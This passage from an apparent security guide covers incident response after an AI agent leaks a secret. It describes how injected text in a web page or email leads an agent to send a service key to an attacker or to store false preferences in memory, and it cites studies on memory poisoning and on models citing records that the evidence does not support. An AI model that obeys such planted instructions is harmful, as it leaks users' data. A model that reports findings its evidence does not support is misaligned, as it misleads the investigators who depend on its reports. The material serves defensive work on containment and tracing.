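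A secret that the agent has read may be in several of these places at once.

| Where the secret is | Evidence | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's context | A recorded tool result that contains the secret | End the run and discard the context |
| Lasting storage | Records of what the program wrote to memory, summaries, files and logs, plus a search for the secret itself | Remove every copy it can find |
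| Outside the system | Sent messages, web requests, domain name lookups, use of the key from an unfamiliar address, or an alarm from a decoy key | Replace the secret if possible, and otherwise limit the harm |

An empty network log rules out a leak only if it covers every route out. This evidence matters much more for the customer file than for a key. The company can assume a key has leaked because it is easy to replace, but warning thousands of customers about a leak that never happened is expensive.

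An outside company that hosts the model also has a copy of the secret, but a contract usually governs that copy, unlike an attacker's.

### The order of the response

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US government's standards agency, NIST, separates containment, which stops an incident from spreading, from eradication, which removes its effects. For an agent, the steps could go as follows.

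1. Stop the run, along with any other agents or scheduled jobs that share its memory.
2. Withdraw its tools and block its network access, using controls the agent cannot change.
3. Replace every credential the agent read or could have read.
4. Save the context, logs and memory as evidence in a protected store, then discard the context and start afresh.
5. Trace copies in memory, summaries, logs, caches and files.
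6. Work out what left, who received it and whom the company must tell.

Steps one to three come first because they help even when nobody yet knows what happened. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar order for an agent with a hidden compromise, and also recommends making shared storage read-only. It suggests restoring network access gradually, after issuing new credentials and running tests with decoys.

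Investigators sometimes leave an attacker connected to watch what they do. NIST warns that this delay can be dangerous and advises the team to talk to its lawyers first. The evidence saved in step 4 contains another copy of the secret, so few people should have access to it.

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) automates part of this response inside the agent's loop. After a tool call, the agent checks for incidents described by a written rule, such as a sensitive file copied into an unprotected folder. In that case, it deletes the copy, ends the original task and writes a new rule against similar plans. Detection, clean-up and prevention each succeeded more than 90% of the time across three kinds of agent. This is useful for accidents, but poorly suited to attacks, because an agent that is obeying an attacker would be investigating itself.

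### Why telling the model to forget removes nothing

An instruction to forget the key only adds a line to the context and leaves the key where it was.

Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, tested ways to make a running agent forget a secret on three sets of tasks, mainly with a small open model. After they deleted the stored memory record, the agent still revealed the secret in 86% to 100% of episodes, the same as when nobody had tried to remove it. Telling the agent to forget seemed to work better than deletion when the researchers asked one ordinary question. When they asked in six different ways, at least one question recovered the secret every time, and asking what the agent had been told to forget was often enough.

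In another test, a user ruled out one of two similar providers and then withdrew that preference. Agents that had never known about the preference avoided the provider 32% of the time, but agents told to forget it avoided the provider every time. They never mentioned the reason, so a filter searching their answers would have found nothing.

Yao and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard: the agent must behave as if it had never read the secret. Suppose a session has *T* steps and the secret enters at step τ. Everything before τ is the same as it would have been without the secret, so the program can keep it. Anything later may depend on the secret. The program has to go back to the state before τ and repeat the rest with the secret removed, which takes

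$$T-\tau+1$$

steps. They prove that, in the worst case, no exact method that works from the saved states can take fewer. If the agent read a key at step 40 of 50, the program repeats 11 steps. In their tests this worked as well as a full restart, with about a ninth of the recomputation. It doesn't undo messages the agent has already sent. After an attack, the program must also go back to before the agent read the attacker's text. For a job as short as Alice's, starting again is simpler.

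The restart also has to rebuild the model server's cache, which stores earlier calculations for reuse. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite an audit in which cached material from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed all 25. They expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session's state between turns.

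### Attackers' instructions in memory

Starting a fresh context doesn't help if the agent loads the attacker's text back from memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the instruction as a preference and apply it to every later invoice.

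Researchers put one malicious passage in a tool result during the first of a series of tasks, then watched the later sessions with five memory systems. Depending on the memory system, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs. When the researchers tuned the passage's wording to each system, that rose to 30% to 71%.

Deleting the original entry would not have completed the clean-up after the tuned attacks, because 37% to 63% of the later sessions that retrieved the attacker's text retrieved a version written after the original. An agent that ignored an injection at first may still have stored it. With one memory system, the agent obeyed the passage immediately in only 4% of runs but in some later session in 30%.

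The risk also varies by model. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) got GPT-5.5 to save false memories in up to 99.8% of attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of 200 false memories meant to change an agent's actions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that defences against prompt injection only partly cover these attacks, so designers can't assume that their existing protection extends to memory. The safest repair is to restore the memory from a protected copy made before the attacker's email arrived, although this also erases anything useful the agent has learned since.

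### Finding the copies

A text search can find a key, but it may miss a customer's circumstances once a model has reworded them. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) describes a user who deletes the messages saying that the user lives in Paris, but later answers still reveal the location. Ohrimenko also asked Microsoft's Copilot to remove a sensitive fact. The fact disappeared from the saved memories and Copilot said it would not retain it, but a later answer used it because it was still in the chat history.

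To find reworded copies, the program needs a provenance record, which lists what was in the model's context when it wrote each new item. If context(*m*′) is that list for item *m*′, then everything that might carry information from item *m* is

$$\mathrm{Dep}(m)=\{m\}\;\cup\bigcup_{m'\,:\,m\in\mathrm{context}(m')}\mathrm{Dep}(m').$$

The company removes the item, everything the model wrote with that item in its context, everything it wrote with those texts in its context, and so on. For example, a customer's record might lead to a draft reply, then to a summary of the session, then to a note in memory. The company can trace these texts only if someone recorded what was in the model's context when it wrote each one.

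The rule deletes too much for the same reason that label creep occurs. If every context includes the previous message, deleting one message means deleting all the later ones. Ohrimenko's own system reduces the loss by giving the model only the five most relevant earlier messages.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters to have a record of which summaries drew on which entries. They gave an agent a made-up secret code, let the program build a summary, and deleted the original entry. One direct question still recovered the code in about two thirds of cases, and never from an agent that hadn't seen it. When the program also removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted entry, the code was never recovered. The benchmark had complete provenance records, which a real company may not have. A filter that stopped the agent from saving the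 code again did not remove the copies already saved.

Ordinary logs leave out much of the information needed to trace a secret. Shah and Kathrotia propose a record each time text moves: when the agent reads something, condenses its history, writes to memory, acts or restores an earlier state. Each record lists the inputs, outputs, sources and approvals, and includes a digital fingerprint of the previous record so that tampering can be detected. In 120 runs with deliberate faults, the step responsible could be identified from these records 98.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls. Without the links between inputs and outputs, the figure fell to 48.3%. The researchers chose faults that their records were designed to catch, so the advantage may well be smaller in practice. The records take up little space, about half a megabyte per thousand, not counting the stored text.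 Tamper-evident logs still seem to be rare. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works and found little reporting of them.

Investigators can also draw conclusions that a log doesn't support. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 which record an agent had cited for an action, but withheld the table that linked the agent's short labels to the records. In 28 cases, the model should have answered that the evidence didn't identify the record. It named one anyway in 26 of them, and 22 of those guesses happened to be correct. With the table, it gave a supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases, while a simple lookup program was right every time. The company should keep such tables and use ordinary code for the lookups.

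Tools such as NeuroTaint can speed up the search, but they also depend on what the log contains. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes another such tool, which works backwards from a suspicious tool call to the injected text.

### If the service key leaked

Suppose Alice's agent obeyed the hidden paragraph and fetched the attacker's address with the 128-bit key attached. The company stops the run, takes away the agent's fetch and email tools, cancels the key and issues a new one.

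Replacing a key works because every copy in the context, the logs and the attacker's server becomes useless once the service rejects the old key, so the company doesn't have to find them all. The company should replace the key even if the key never left the context. The new key should be kept behind a credential broker, or an attacker could steal it the same way with another injection.

The company still has to discard the context and check the memory, because the hidden paragraph may have survived there. It also has to find out what the attacker did before the cancellation. The service's log is the best evidence, since it records each use of the key. If the attacker created more keys, the company has to cancel those too. If the attacker downloaded orders, customer data has leaked, and replacing the key can't undo that.

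### If the customer file leaked

If the agent sent the attacker the customer file, the company stops the run and withdraws the tools as before, then replaces what it can, such as passwords. The rest can't be cancelled like a key, because the attacker can use it without going through a service that could refuse access. The company can't give a customer a new medical history, a trade secret is worth little once a competitor knows it, and a personal message stays embarrassing.

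Starting afresh and tracing the internal copies won't affect the attacker's copy, but these steps matter more here than for the key, because each internal copy could leak again. A search for customers' names will find some of these copies, and the provenance record should lead to the summaries and notes that leave the names out.

The company then needs to know exactly which records the attacker received. If it logged only the time and destination of the outgoing request, it may have to assume that the attacker received the whole file. Keeping the request's full text, under restricted access, may let it show that the attacker received only 40 records, for example. NIST advises looking beyond the systems known to be affected, because a superficial search can miss part of an incident and let it continue.

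An organisation's duty to notify people of a breach depends on its sector, its location, where its customers live and what its contracts require, and NIST notes that the laws change often. Lawyers should therefore be involved from the start, before the trace is finished. They have to decide whether the company must notify anyone if the file reached only the agent's context and the company hosting the model. If the attacker has the records, prompt notice at least gives customers a reason to distrust a caller who knows what they ordered.
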